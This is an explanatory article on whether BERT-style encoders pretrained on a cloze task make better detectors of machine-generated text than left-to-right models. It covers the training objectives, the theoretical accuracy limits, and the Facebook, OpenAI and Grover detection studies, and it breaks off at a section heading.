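# Bidirectional Transformers pretrained on a cloze task as detectors of machine-generated text

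## How a cloze-pretrained Transformer becomes a detector

A machine-text detector is a classifier that labels a passage as written by a person or by a language model, called the generator. It outputs either the label itself or a score that a threshold turns into a label. Since 2019, a common way to build a detector has been to take BERT or a closely related neural network, which has already learned to fill in hidden words in ordinary text, and train it further on passages of known origin. Filling in hidden words is called the cloze task. Wilson Taylor proposed it in 1953 as a way to measure how readable a text is.

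Researchers disagree about whether a cloze-trained network is the right starting point for a detector. Such a network uses the words on both sides of each gap, while most generators write from left to right, choosing each word based on the words before it. Some studies found that two-sided context helps a detector outperform left-to-right models of similar design. A prominent study from 2019 found that a detector does best when it has the same design as the generator, and more recent work favours large left-to-right models. Much of the dispute is about what each kind of training rewards.

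### Attention with and without a direction

All of these networks are Transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assign each token a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two sizes: a base model with 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, and a large one with 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

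Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer computes three things from the vector at each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to position j is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query vector. The output at position i is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, which further computation in the layer then refines.

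In an encoder such as BERT, these sums run over the whole text, which makes the attention bidirectional. In a decoder such as GPT-2, a "causal mask" sets the weight of every later position to zero, so the sum for position i covers only that position and those before it. In the sentence "my dog is hairy", the decoder's vector for "dog" depends only on "my" and "dog", while the encoder's depends on all four words.

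A decoder's mask makes the network predict the next word without seeing it. The vector at "is" contains no information about "hairy", so a network that predicts "hairy" from that vector must have learned something about dogs or about English. Without the mask, the vector at "is" would take in "hairy" in the first layer, and the network could copy it.

In a bidirectional network with several layers, information about a word can reach its own position even if that position is barred from attending to the word. In the first layer, the vector at "dog" takes in information from "hairy". In the second layer, the position of "hairy" attends to the vector at "dog", which now contains information about "hairy". Devlin and colleagues describe this effect when they write that bidirectional conditioning would let each word indirectly "see itself". Training a bidirectional network to predict a word therefore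 requires removing that word from the input.

### The two pretraining losses

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, set the two objectives next to each other. For a text x of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and with x̃ standing for the same text with some tokens hidden, they are

left-to-right loss = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t

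cloze loss = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the hidden positions i only

The left-to-right model computes its probabilities under the causal mask, and the cloze model computes its own with bidirectional attention.

The left-to-right model makes four predictions on "my dog is hairy": "my" from nothing, "dog" from "my", "is" from "my dog", and "hairy" from "my dog is". Suppose it gives the correct words probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.001. The losses are then 4.6, 3.9, 1.6 and 6.9, which total about 17.

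The cloze model makes a prediction only where a word is missing. If the missing word is "hairy", the model sees "my dog is", the same context the left-to-right model had, because nothing follows. If the missing word is "dog", the model sees both "my" before it and "is hairy" after it, which narrow the candidates considerably. If it then gives "dog" a probability of 0.25, the loss for the whole sentence is 1.4. This loss can't be compared with the left-to-right model's total as a measure of skill, because it comes from one easier guess instead of four harder ones.

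BERT's training procedure chooses 15% of token positions at random for prediction. If it chooses "dog" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a special mask symbol 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time, giving perhaps "my apple is hairy", and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. In every case, the model is trained to predict the original word.

The mixture is used because the mask symbol never occurs in the texts the network will later process. Since any visible word might be a substitute, the encoder has to keep a context-sensitive vector for every position. Random substitution affects only 1.5% of all tokens, and Devlin and colleagues saw no sign of harm from it.

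The exact masking recipe matters little once a network is trained further. On a test of logical inference between sentences, BERT scored 84.2% with the standard mixture, 84.3% when the procedure always used the mask symbol, and 83.6% when it used only random words. The 15% masking rate isn't special either. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried rates from 20% to 50% and found no single best one across tasks and model sizes.

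BERT gets a training signal only from the hidden tokens, about one in seven, while a left-to-right model gets one from every token, so BERT needs more steps to converge. Later designs address this inefficiency in several ways, such as replaced-token detection, in which the network marks the words that another model has swapped.

### The "cloze-driven" variant

At about the same time as BERT, Baevski, Edunov and colleagues at Facebook found a way to predict every token from both sides without hiding anything in the input. Their model, described in *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019), has two separate stacks of layers, called towers. The forward tower runs left to right under a causal mask, and the backward tower runs right to left under the mirror image of that mask. The towers exchange no information until a final attention layer joins them at the top.

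To predict token i, that final layer can use the forward states at positions before i and the backward states at positions after i. For "dog", it uses the forward state at "my" and the backward states at "is" and "hairy". The backward state at "is" encodes only "is hairy", so the prediction does not depend on "dog" itself. The same holds for every other word, and all four contribute to the loss.

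The drawback of the two-tower model is that it combines left and right context only at the end, whereas BERT combines them in every layer.

Baevski and colleagues also tested whether predicting a word from both sides at once works better than training each direction separately with its own next-word loss. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the joint loss gave an average score of 80.9 and the two separate losses gave 79.3. Adding the separate losses to the joint one gave 80.4, no better than the joint loss alone. The joint task is also much easier, with a perplexity of about 4 for the cloze model against 27 to 30 for the single directions.

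The name "cloze-driven pretraining" can mislead readers of the detection literature. Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) use it in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* to describe a bidirectional detector that they initialised from RoBERTa, a retrained BERT from 2019, not from the two-tower model.

### From encoder to classifier

Pretraining produces a network that outputs probabilities for missing words. Fine-tuning turns it into a detector with a small change to the network itself.

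First the tokeniser cuts the passage into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, 30,000 entries in BERT's case, and puts a special classification symbol in front. The encoder then processes the sequence and produces a final vector h at each position. The detector keeps the vector at the first position, which through bidirectional attention has had access to the whole passage, and maps it to a single number, the score:

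s = u·h + b

The only new parameters are the vector u and the constant b, which add 1,025 numbers to BERT-large's 340 million. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score s into a number between 0 and 1, which Bakhtin and colleagues take as the probability that a person wrote the passage.

Training minimises binary cross-entropy. For a passage with score s, the loss is −log σ(s) if a human wrote it and −log(1 − σ(s)) if a machine did. A score of 2.2, for example, gives σ(2.2) = 0.90, so the loss is −log 0.90 = 0.105 for a human passage and −log 0.10 = 2.3 for a machine passage.

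The slope of the loss with respect to the score s is σ(s) minus the correct label, which is 1 for human text and 0 for machine text. When σ(s) is 0.90, the slope is −0.10 if the text is human and 0.90 if it is machine-generated, so the wrong prediction produces a slope nine times as large in magnitude. Fine-tuning of this kind propagates the gradient back through every layer and updates all the encoder's parameters along with the newly added ones.

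An earlier version of the Facebook study, *Real or Fake?* (Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues, 2019), used a ranking loss, which trained the network to score a human passage at least one point above a machine passage with the same surrounding text. This loss makes scores comparable only within such a pair, whereas cross-entropy requires one scale for all passages. The group later reported similar findings with both losses.

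Encoders accept a limited length of text (512 tokens for BERT), so long documents must be split. The Facebook group cut documents into blocks of 160 tokens. In training, each block carried the label of its document, and at test time the detector averaged its outputs across the blocks. If three blocks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the document scores 0.77, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so it is labeled "human".

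#### Other ways to read out an answer

Classifying a text from the vector at the first position makes sense only when attention runs both ways, because in a decoder that vector depends only on the first token. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore averaged the final vectors over all positions in their left-to-right detectors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used the average for every model they compared on whole-text classification, so differences between those models do not come from different readouts. Baevski and colleagues joined the vectors at the first and last positions.

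Another approach discards the new layer and treats detection as a cloze task. In *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder*, Jin, Ashrafi and colleagues (2025) put each Chinese passage into a template. The template contains a statement that a person or an algorithm may have produced the text, a question about its source, the passage itself, and the words "the answer is" followed by two masked characters. The network has to fill these with the two-character word for either "human" or "algorithm", and the loss covers only those two positions.

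The template has the advantage of using an output layer that pretraining has already fitted to this kind of prediction, whereas u and b start from arbitrary values. Jin and colleagues report that the template improved accuracy on unfamiliar text compared with the standard head.

They say they classified passages with the comparison decoder using its final vector at the first token. But every input to that decoder opened with the same instruction, so under a strict causal mask this vector would be identical for all passages and could not distinguish them. Presumably the code used another position, or the attention was not strictly causal.

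### Where the machine passages come from

A generator writes text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token, drawing one, and appending it. After "my dog is", for example, it might give "barking" a probability of 0.4, "asleep" 0.3, "old" 0.15, "hairy" 0.1 and "purple" 0.05. The rule for drawing a token shapes the text that the detector has to recognise.

Plain sampling draws from these probabilities unchanged. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely words and rescales their probabilities, so k = 2 leaves "barking" at 0.57 and "asleep" at 0.43. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely words, the nucleus, whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.8, it keeps three words, because the first two sum to only 0.7, and rescales their probabilities to 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18. The size of the nucleus changes from step to step with the generator's confidence,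 while k stays fixed. With these settings, neither top-k nor nucleus sampling can produce "my dog is hairy".

Bakhtin and colleagues used top-k sampling with k = 10 in 2019 and made plain sampling the default in the 2020 version. Each of their machine passages had 160 tokens, of which 120 or 140 came from a real document and the remaining 40 or 20 from the generator. They found that the task grew harder as the generated part grew shorter. Accuracy in this set-up therefore can't be compared directly with accuracy on passages written entirely by a generator.

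### The score an ideal detector would give

Cross-entropy has a known optimum, and it says what a detector is trying to approximate. Write P_H(x) for the probability that the human source produces passage x, and P_M(x) for the probability that the generator does. If training draws equally from both, the expected loss on x is proportional to

−P_H(x) log σ(s) − P_M(x) log(1 − σ(s))

Setting the slope with respect to s to zero gives σ(s) = P_H(x) / (P_H(x) + P_M(x)), and so

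s(x) = log P_H(x) − log P_M(x)

The ideal score is the log of the ratio of a passage's probability under the human source to its probability under the generator. The 2.2 in the earlier example is the log of 9, so an ideal detector gives that score to a passage nine times as likely to come from the human source as from the generator. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, training would produce this score given unlimited data, a network with enough capacity, and a generator that can produce every text the human source can.

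The same ratio also catches at least as much machine text as any other score, for any fixed rate of false alarms on human text. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests.

Nobody can compute P_H, so some detectors use a second language model in its place and calculate an approximate ratio. A fine-tuned encoder learns the difference between the two probabilities from labelled samples, without calculating either one.

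The other half of the formula, log P_M(x), is easier to obtain. Under plain sampling, it is the generator's left-to-right loss on the passage with the sign reversed. A left-to-right model routinely produces this kind of quantity, while BERT assigns no probability to a whole passage. This gives advocates of generator-like detectors a reasonable starting argument, but not a conclusive one, because the score depends on where the two probabilities differ, and two-sided context may help find those places.

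#### How accurate any detector can be

If some passages can come from either source, even the ideal detector makes mistakes. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the limit in terms of total variation, a distance between the two distributions:

TV = ½ Σₓ |P_H(x) − P_M(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no texts. With equal numbers of human and machine passages, a detector's highest possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV).

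Suppose there are only three possible texts, which the human source produces with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the generator with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The total variation distance is ½(0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, so no detector can exceed 65% accuracy. The best rule labels the first text human and the third machine, and has to guess on the second. A larger encoder would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do better.

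More text can make detection easier. In the toy world, two independent texts from the same source raise the distance to 0.45 and the ceiling to 72.5%. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, unless the two distributions are identical. The number of samples needed for a given performance grows with the inverse square of the distance between the generator's writing and human writing, so if that distance halves, the detector needs about four times as many samples.

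The words of a single essay are not independent samples, though. Schnell points out that extra text cannot make the best possible detector worse, but that guaranteeing its error shrinks to zero requires further assumptions.

Koike and colleagues show that a detector's advantage over guessing is also at most √(D/8), where D is the ideal score averaged over human passages. If D is 0.08, the advantage is at most 0.1 and accuracy at most 60%. The expected loss in left-to-right pretraining on human text equals D plus a constant, so training a generator to a lower loss also lowers this limit.

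Truncated sampling can make detection much easier than the generator's quality would suggest. Human writers fairly often use words outside the generator's ten most likely choices, which a top-10 generator never does. The ideal score against that generator is infinite for any passage containing such a word, so a limit based on that score no longer constrains detection.

All of this concerns one human source and one generator. As Schnell stresses, human prose has no single distribution, and each model, prompt and sampling rule gives a different P_M. A detector trained on one generator approximates the ratio for that generator, and another generator's ratio may rank the same passages differently.

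### Accuracy, false positives and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of passages labeled correctly. Random guessing scores 50% on a test set that is half human and half machine text. The 2019 Facebook study instead reported precision at 1, the share of trials in which the real passage scored higher than all ten machine-generated alternatives. Random guessing scores about 9% on that measure, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

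The false-positive rate is the share of human passages that the detector labels as machine text, and the true-positive rate is the share of machine passages that it catches. Moving the threshold to catch more machine text also mislabels more human text. The true-positive rate cannot exceed the false-positive rate plus TV. In the toy world, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate could catch at most 31% of machine text.

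AUROC summarises the trade-off across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine passage ranks as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores above are higher for human text, so their sign must be flipped first. Chakraborty and colleagues give an upper bound on AUROC of ½ + TV − TV²/2. For the toy world, the bound is 0.755 and the ideal detector reaches 0.71.

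Even a detector with a high AUROC can be wrong about most of the essays it flags if machine-written essays are rare. Schnell imagines a detector that catches 95% of machine essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, in a population where 1% of essays are machine-written. Of 10,000 essays, it flags 95 machine essays and 495 human ones, so about 16% of its flags are correct. The detector's output probabilities also need adjusting for the base rate. If a network trained on an even mixture outputs 0.90 for "machine", the corresponding probability at a base rate of 1% is about 8%.

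### Two questions in one

To judge whether cloze pretraining helps a detector, we can compare it with no pretraining or with a different pretraining task. The baseline for the first comparison is the same network, trained from random initial values on the labelled passages alone. A gain over that baseline shows that exposure to a large body of unlabelled text is useful, but not that the cloze task was responsible, because left-to-right pretraining on the same text might have helped as much.

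The claim that cloze pretraining helps can also mean that it helps more than left-to-right pretraining, and researchers disagree about this. A fair test needs two networks of the same size, trained for the same time on the same text. The pretraining loss and the attention mask used during fine-tuning can each be bidirectional or left-to-right, and a study can vary them together or separately.

Devlin and colleagues changed the pretraining task and the attention mask together. They trained a left-to-right version of BERT-base on the same data, kept its causal mask during fine-tuning, and compared it with a cloze version. Both versions were trained without BERT's secondary sentence-pair task. The left-to-right version scored about ten points lower on question answering (77.8 against 87.9) and nine points lower on recognising paraphrases (77.5 against 86.5), but only half a point lower on judging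 whether a film review is positive or negative (92.1 against 92.6). Of these tasks, the last is closest in form to detection, since both assign one label to one passage.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues separated the effect of the pretraining task from that of bidirectional attention. They trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters and gave all of them bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, however they had been pretrained. Cloze pretraining generally gave better results, most clearly on question answering and whole-text classification. Models pretrained left to right learned faster early on and were less sensitive to fine-tuning settings. Pretraining left to right first and then on the cloze task gave better results than cloze pretraining alone for the same amount of computing.

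Neither study tested detection, and success on these tasks may not carry over to it. The tasks mostly test understanding of a text's meaning, whereas the ideal detector score depends on how probable the text's exact wording is under two sources. Detection experiments have tended to lack such controls. In the 2020 Facebook study, for example, the bidirectional detector had 355 million parameters and the left-to-right one had 203 million.

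## The case for bidirectional cloze pretraining

A generator chooses each word using only the words before it, because the later ones don't exist yet. A detector receives the finished passage, so it can use the words on both sides. Supporters of bidirectional detectors argue that a network with access to the whole passage at once will judge it better, and that learning to fill in hidden words prepares it well for this.

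The view developed in 2019 and 2020 through experiments by Facebook and OpenAI on GPT-2 and similar generators. Current generators write far better, so the accuracies below are historical and don't show what a detector can do today.

### Machine text in a human context

Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook came to detection from text generation. Developers at the time usually used the same model to write candidate texts and choose among them, and the Facebook researchers wanted to know whether a separate network would choose better. If it could tell machine text from human text, they could use its scores to improve the generator's output.

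They used three collections of English text. Books holds about half a billion words of fiction in 16 genres, CCNews about 16 billion words of news, and Wikitext 103 million words from Wikipedia. On each collection they trained two kinds of generator. One wrote from left to right, completing a passage that began with text from a real document. The other wrote from right to left, supplying the opening for a real ending. Every machine passage was therefore mostly human text, with a short generated stretch at one end.

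For the in-domain test, the researchers retrained the generator on the same collection from different random starting values and tested the detectors on the new copy's output. A detector that had learned only the quirks of one trained network would have done badly.

The simplest detector gave each token in the vocabulary one learned number and added the numbers up, ignoring word order. Two others were BiLSTMs. An LSTM is an older kind of network that carries a running summary along the text one token at a time, and a BiLSTM runs one in each direction and joins the results. The left-to-right Transformer had the same number of parameters as the main generator, 203 million, and started from left-to-right pretraining. Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) gave the accuracies in the longer version of the study, which first circulated as *Energy-Based Models for Text*:

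| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Books (%) | CCNews (%) | Wikitext (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of tokens | 0.1 | 59.8 | 58.6 | 56.3 |
| Small BiLSTM | 49 | 84.7 | 77.6 | 71.0 |
| Large BiLSTM | 129 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 72.8 |
| Left-to-right Transformer | 203 | 91.7 | 88.4 | 76.4 |
| Generator's own likelihood | 203 | 57.1 | 50.8 | 50.5 |

Word choice alone does little to expose machine-generated text when people wrote at least three quarters of every passage, and networks that use context do much better. Detection was harder in news than in fiction, even though CCNews supplied about 30 times as much training text. The researchers attribute this to the generator writing news more convincingly, and the low Wikitext scores to varied subject matter and a small training set.

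The score in the last row of the table is the probability that the generator that produced the training passages gives to a whole passage. This method uses no trained detector, and on news and Wikipedia text it was hardly better than guessing.

This may be partly because most of each machine passage is human text, whose probability varies a great deal with its subject. The group's 2019 ranking test removes most of this variation, because the ten machine alternatives share the real passage's context. In that test, the real passage was the least probable of the eleven in 68.2% of trials on Books, compared with about 9% by chance. So the generator's probabilities did contain evidence of machine authorship, at least when it sampled from its ten most likely words, but a single threshold across unrelated passages failed to extract it.

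### How the encoder came out ahead

The study's first bidirectional Transformer, a BERT-base model with 125 million parameters, did worse than the left-to-right one. In the 2019 test with ten machine-generated alternatives, it ranked the real passage first in 89.7% of trials on Books, 79.6% on CCNews and 69.7% on Wikitext, compared with 93.6%, 86.7% and 75.0% for the left-to-right detector. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded at the time that detectors work better when their complexity matches the generator's.

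For the longer version, they switched to a larger encoder with 24 layers and 355 million parameters, initialized from RoBERTa's pretrained weights. They trained both this encoder and the left-to-right Transformer on passages from all three collections combined. The encoder scored 94.1% on both Books and CCNews, while the left-to-right Transformer scored 90.4% and 88.5%. The encoder made 39% fewer mistakes on Books and 49% fewer on CCNews.

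Pooling the collections does not explain the gap, because the left-to-right detector did about as well when trained on each collection separately (91.7% and 88.4%). The group gave no Wikitext figure for the encoder because RoBERTa's pretraining covered all of Wikipedia, not just the training portion. The evaluation used up to 60,000 human passages per collection, so chance in the choice of test passages can't account for a four-to-six-point difference. Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the researchers report one figure per detector and no spread over repeated runs.

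Bakhtin and colleagues were more guarded about the cause of this gain than later writers, who cite it as evidence for bidirectional detectors. In reporting the gain, Bakhtin and colleagues mention both that the encoder was pretrained on a cloze task and that it has almost twice as many parameters. Their summary of what makes a detector better lists a bigger model, more varied training text and longer generated passages, but not reading direction. A perplexity experiment in the same paper bears more directly on the attention mask.

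It is also unclear which sampling rule was used to generate the machine text for these tests. Bakhtin and colleagues reported the same accuracies in a November 2019 revision of their first paper, which describes top-10 sampling, and in the 2020 version, which describes plain sampling. The two rules would be unlikely to give results identical to a decimal place, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The ranking of the detectors presumably still holds, since they were all tested on the same text, but the accuracies themselves are hard to interpret.

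### Detecting GPT-2

OpenAI's interest in detection was more practical. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and, concerned about misuse, released the model's four sizes one at a time over nine months, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. In May it published a large set of GPT-2 outputs and human-written web pages from WebText, the model's training set, which other researchers could use to build detectors.

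An encoder had to beat two simple methods, which Clark, Radford and Wu describe in OpenAI's notes on the data. For the first, they counted the words and word pairs in each text, gave less weight to those that are common across all the texts, and fitted a logistic regression to the result. On text from the largest GPT-2, this detector was 92.7% accurate when the generator sampled from its 40 most likely words, and 74.3% accurate when it sampled without that limit. For the smallest GPT-2, the figures were 96.8% and 88.3%.

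One explanation for the gap between the sampling rules is vocabulary. A generator restricted to its most likely words uses too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, and a detector based on word counts can pick this up directly.

The other method set a threshold on the total probability that GPT-2, with no further training, gave to a text. Using the largest GPT-2, it identified that model's top-40 text 81.8% of the time, well below the rate for the word-count method. On plain samples, the figures in the notes imply a rate of about 76%, slightly above that of the word-count method.

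These trials gave little support to the idea that a generator is naturally good at detecting its own text. The smallest GPT-2 did as well as the largest at detecting the largest one's top-40 text. The threshold also had to work in opposite directions for the two sampling rules, because plain samples were less probable than human text and top-40 samples were more probable. Someone who doesn't know how a text was sampled therefore can't tell whether a high probability indicates human or machine text. These results are for an untrained threshold, though, and fine-tuning might make a generator a better detector.

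OpenAI released a trained detector with the largest GPT-2 in November 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes fine-tuning RoBERTa, in its base and large sizes, to separate GPT-2's output from WebText. The headline result is about 95% accuracy on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The tests used 5,000 texts of each kind, each 510 tokens long, so the detector made about 500 mistakes in 10,000. The headline figure does not show how many of these were human texts wrongly flagged and how many were machine texts missed.

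The sampling rule affected accuracy here too. When OpenAI trained and tested RoBERTa-large on the same kind of text from the largest GPT-2, the model was 99.1% accurate on top-40 samples and 96.0% on nucleus samples. Accuracy also rose with the length of the text, passing roughly 90% at 100 tokens, or about 70 English words. The detector did better on short texts if its training examples varied in length.

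OpenAI did not think 95% was enough for the detector to work alone. It recommended combining it with metadata, human judgement and public education.

Facebook's researchers tried their own RoBERTa-based encoder on the same public data, fine-tuning it on each type of GPT-2 text in turn. On the largest GPT-2, Bakhtin and colleagues report 99.0% accuracy for plain samples and 95.0% for top-40 samples. Set beside the two simple methods, the results look like this:

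| Detector, on text from the largest GPT-2 | Plain sampling (%) | Top-40 sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word and word-pair counts | 74.3 | 92.7 |
| Total probability under GPT-2 | about 76 | 81.8 |
| Facebook's RoBERTa-based encoder | 99.0 | 95.0 |

The encoder beats the word counts by about 2 points on top-40 text and 25 points on plain samples. A likely reason is that plain sampling keeps the overall mix of words close to the human one but occasionally picks a word that doesn't fit its context. A detector that reads words in context can catch these errors, which word counts miss. This is good evidence that context helps a detector, but it doesn't show that the context has to come from both sides, because a left-to-right network also reads words in context.

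### A comparison without published numbers

Testing whether reading direction matters requires fine-tuning a left-to-right network on the same task. Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI did this, and report that fine-tuning RoBERTa gave "consistently higher accuracy" than fine-tuning a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity.

The available models allowed close matches in size. RoBERTa-base has 125 million parameters and the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million, while RoBERTa-large has 356 million and the next GPT-2 has 355 million. This makes the comparison much fairer on size than Facebook's. Strikingly, RoBERTa was the better detector, even though it had no role in generating the text and GPT-2 is a close relative of the generator.

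OpenAI does not appear to have published the numbers behind the claim. The report's detection section gives a grid of accuracies for RoBERTa-large, trained and tested on twelve kinds of GPT-2 text, but none for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Judging by their titles, its appendices cover the model-sharing agreement, the release timeline, examples of bias and partners' research. The release post gives only the RoBERTa result. The documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*, the code released with the model, provides weights for two RoBERTa detectors but none for a detector based on GPT-2. Hugging Face's *RoBERTa Base OpenAI Detector*, the public description of the smaller detector, repeats the 95% figure, also without a comparison.

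Outside readers therefore know which network performed better but not by how much, since the wording would fit a lead of half a point or ten points. They also do not know how OpenAI turned GPT-2's vectors into a label, a choice that matters for a decoder. The two networks were also pretrained on different text, and matching their sizes does not correct for that difference.

### From two-sided reading to better detection

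Solaiman and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a detector doesn't have to produce text, so its designers can choose a bidirectional architecture that is better at detection but less useful for writing. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020) put more weight on pretraining in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, the first survey of the field. They write that RoBERTa's advantage "might be due to the superior quality of the bidirectional representations" that the cloze task produces, whereas GPT-2 learns representations from the preceding text only.

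Together, these remarks make up an argument:

- A detector can do without the ability to write.
- A network freed from writing can interpret every word in the light of the words on both sides.
- Cloze pretraining teaches it to do this before it meets a single labelled passage.
- Signs of machine authorship are easier to find in representations of this kind.
- A cloze-pretrained encoder should therefore beat a left-to-right network of the same size, including a copy of the generator.

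The experiments show that a detector does not need to be able to generate text. RoBERTa was never trained to continue a text, yet both groups used it to build accurate detectors of GPT-2's output.

An encoder can use the context on both sides of a word by design, so no experiment is needed to show this. In "the bank was steep", an encoder can use "steep" to identify "bank" as a riverbank early on, while a decoder's vector for "bank" stays ambiguous. But the decoder does not lose the information, because its vector for "steep" has access to "bank". A decoder can combine any two words in a passage at the position of the later one, and a detector that averages over all positions can use the result.

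Probability theory gives a sharper version of this objection. The probability of a passage under any source is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. This is as true of human writing as of a generator's output, whatever order people actually write in. The score of an ideal detector, log P_H(x) − log P_M(x), therefore splits into one term per token:

s(x) = Σₜ [log P_H(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log P_M(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

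No term depends on a later word. Suppose that after "my dog is", human writers choose "hairy" with probability 0.02 and the generator with probability 0.001. The word adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the score, whatever comes next. A left-to-right detector could in principle compute one such term at each position. Facebook's left-to-right Transformer averaged its vectors over all positions. An average of these terms is the ideal score divided by passage length, which was the same for every passage in the study.

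Reading in both directions is therefore not necessary for perfect detection. Its defenders can claim only that a network of limited size, with limited training data, learns a good approximation to the score more easily when it reads both ways. This is plausible because estimating how likely a person is to write each next word is very hard, and a detector may do better with cues that are easier to learn, such as a clumsy join between two halves of a passage.

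Facebook's set-up may have made such cues unusually valuable. In some of its machine passages, the generator started from a human ending and wrote the opening from right to left. A left-to-right detector reads those openings in the reverse of the order in which the generator wrote them. Any handicap this caused wasn't severe, though. In the 2019 ranking test on Wikitext, Bakhtin and colleagues trained the left-to-right detector separately on each kind of passage, with 40 generated tokens. It ranked the real passage first in 83.1% of trials with machine-written openings and 69.7% with machine-written endings.

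The role of cloze pretraining is much less certain. Neither group compares its encoder with a copy that had no pretraining or was pretrained on a different task. The closest comparison in the Facebook results is with the large BiLSTM, which reads in both directions and, as far as the researchers report, had no pretraining. It trailed the pretrained left-to-right Transformer by 5.0 points on Books, 8.3 on CCNews and 3.6 on Wikitext. Reading in both directions was clearly not enough by itself to match the Transformer, although the two networks also differ in architecture and size.

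If cloze pretraining gave a network most of what it needs for detection, the network should need only a small number of labelled examples. In their survey, Jawahar and colleagues checked how many a RoBERTa detector needs to recognise product reviews written by the largest GPT-2. To reach 90% accuracy, the detector needed about 15,000 examples per class for top-k samples, 50,000 for nucleus samples and 200,000 for plain samples. Reviews are short, which makes them hard to classify, and the survey includes no left-to-right detector, which might have needed even more examples. Still, these numbers are large if pretraining had already taught the network most of the task.

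How much context helps to detect machine authorship, beyond vocabulary alone, depends on the task. In Facebook's hybrids, replacing a bag of tokens with a Transformer gained about 32 points on Books. But in a 2020 experiment by Tay and colleagues, described by Jawahar and colleagues, a bag of words did almost as well as a Transformer at identifying a generator's settings, such as its size or sampling rule. Modeling context better adds little when the differences show up in word frequencies.

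The argument's conclusion is that a bidirectional encoder detects machine-generated text better than a left-to-right model of the same size. Only OpenAI's comparison tests this, and OpenAI published no figures for it. Facebook published figures, but its encoder was 75% larger than its left-to-right detector.

The two results are also not fully independent, because both groups started from RoBERTa. Any advantage peculiar to that model, such as the amount of text it was trained on, would have helped both encoders. Good results from an encoder with different pretraining would have made the case for bidirectionality in general much stronger, but the only other encoder in either study, BERT-base, performed worse than a larger left-to-right network.

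### From finding to convention

Reviewers nevertheless accepted the result quickly. By 2020, Jawahar and colleagues could cite work in which RoBERTa detectors performed best on tweets, news articles from several generators, and product reviews. In *Machine Generated Text*, Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022) called fine-tuning large bidirectional models the state of the art. Citing OpenAI, they write that the greater representational power of such models "appears to hold an advantage", and they count the Facebook study as corroboration. They do not discuss the missing figures or the difference in size.

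RoBERTa's success on tweets, news and reviews is good evidence that it makes a strong detector, but weaker evidence about why. Jawahar and colleagues describe the detectors it beat on tweets as bag-of-words models and older neural networks, and a model doesn't need bidirectional attention to beat those.

Researchers still use the method, although newer models have replaced the generators it was built to detect. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses a deliberately simple detector as its baseline, a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa with a single linear layer on top. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) includes comparisons with OpenAI's 2019 detector and a RoBERTa-base fine-tuned for the paper on newer data. Hugging Face, meanwhile, warns users not to rely on the 2019 detector to accuse students of using ChatGPT.

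The finding conflicted with a result from the same year. The Grover team had found that Grover, a generator of news articles, was the best detector of its own text. Solaiman and colleagues describe their own result as partly contrary to this. Jawahar and colleagues call it a contradiction, and note that the Grover team did not test whether BERT, which can also generate text, is the best detector of its own text. If it were, the match between detector and generator would explain BERT's success there as well as Grover's. If BERT did no better on its own text than on other generators' text, the match would seem less important.

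## The case for a detector built like the generator

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a language model that writes news articles, to study machine-written disinformation before anyone produced it at scale. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they compared detectors of Grover's output and found that those made from Grover itself beat those made from BERT and GPT-2. They concluded that a good detector needs an inductive bias similar to the generator's, meaning a tendency to pick up the same patterns in text.

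A Grover detector reads from left to right like the generator, was trained on the same news, and in some tests started as an earlier copy of the same network. Of these similarities, only the reading direction would be a disadvantage for cloze-pretrained encoders in general, since an encoder can also be trained on news.

### Grover and the test articles

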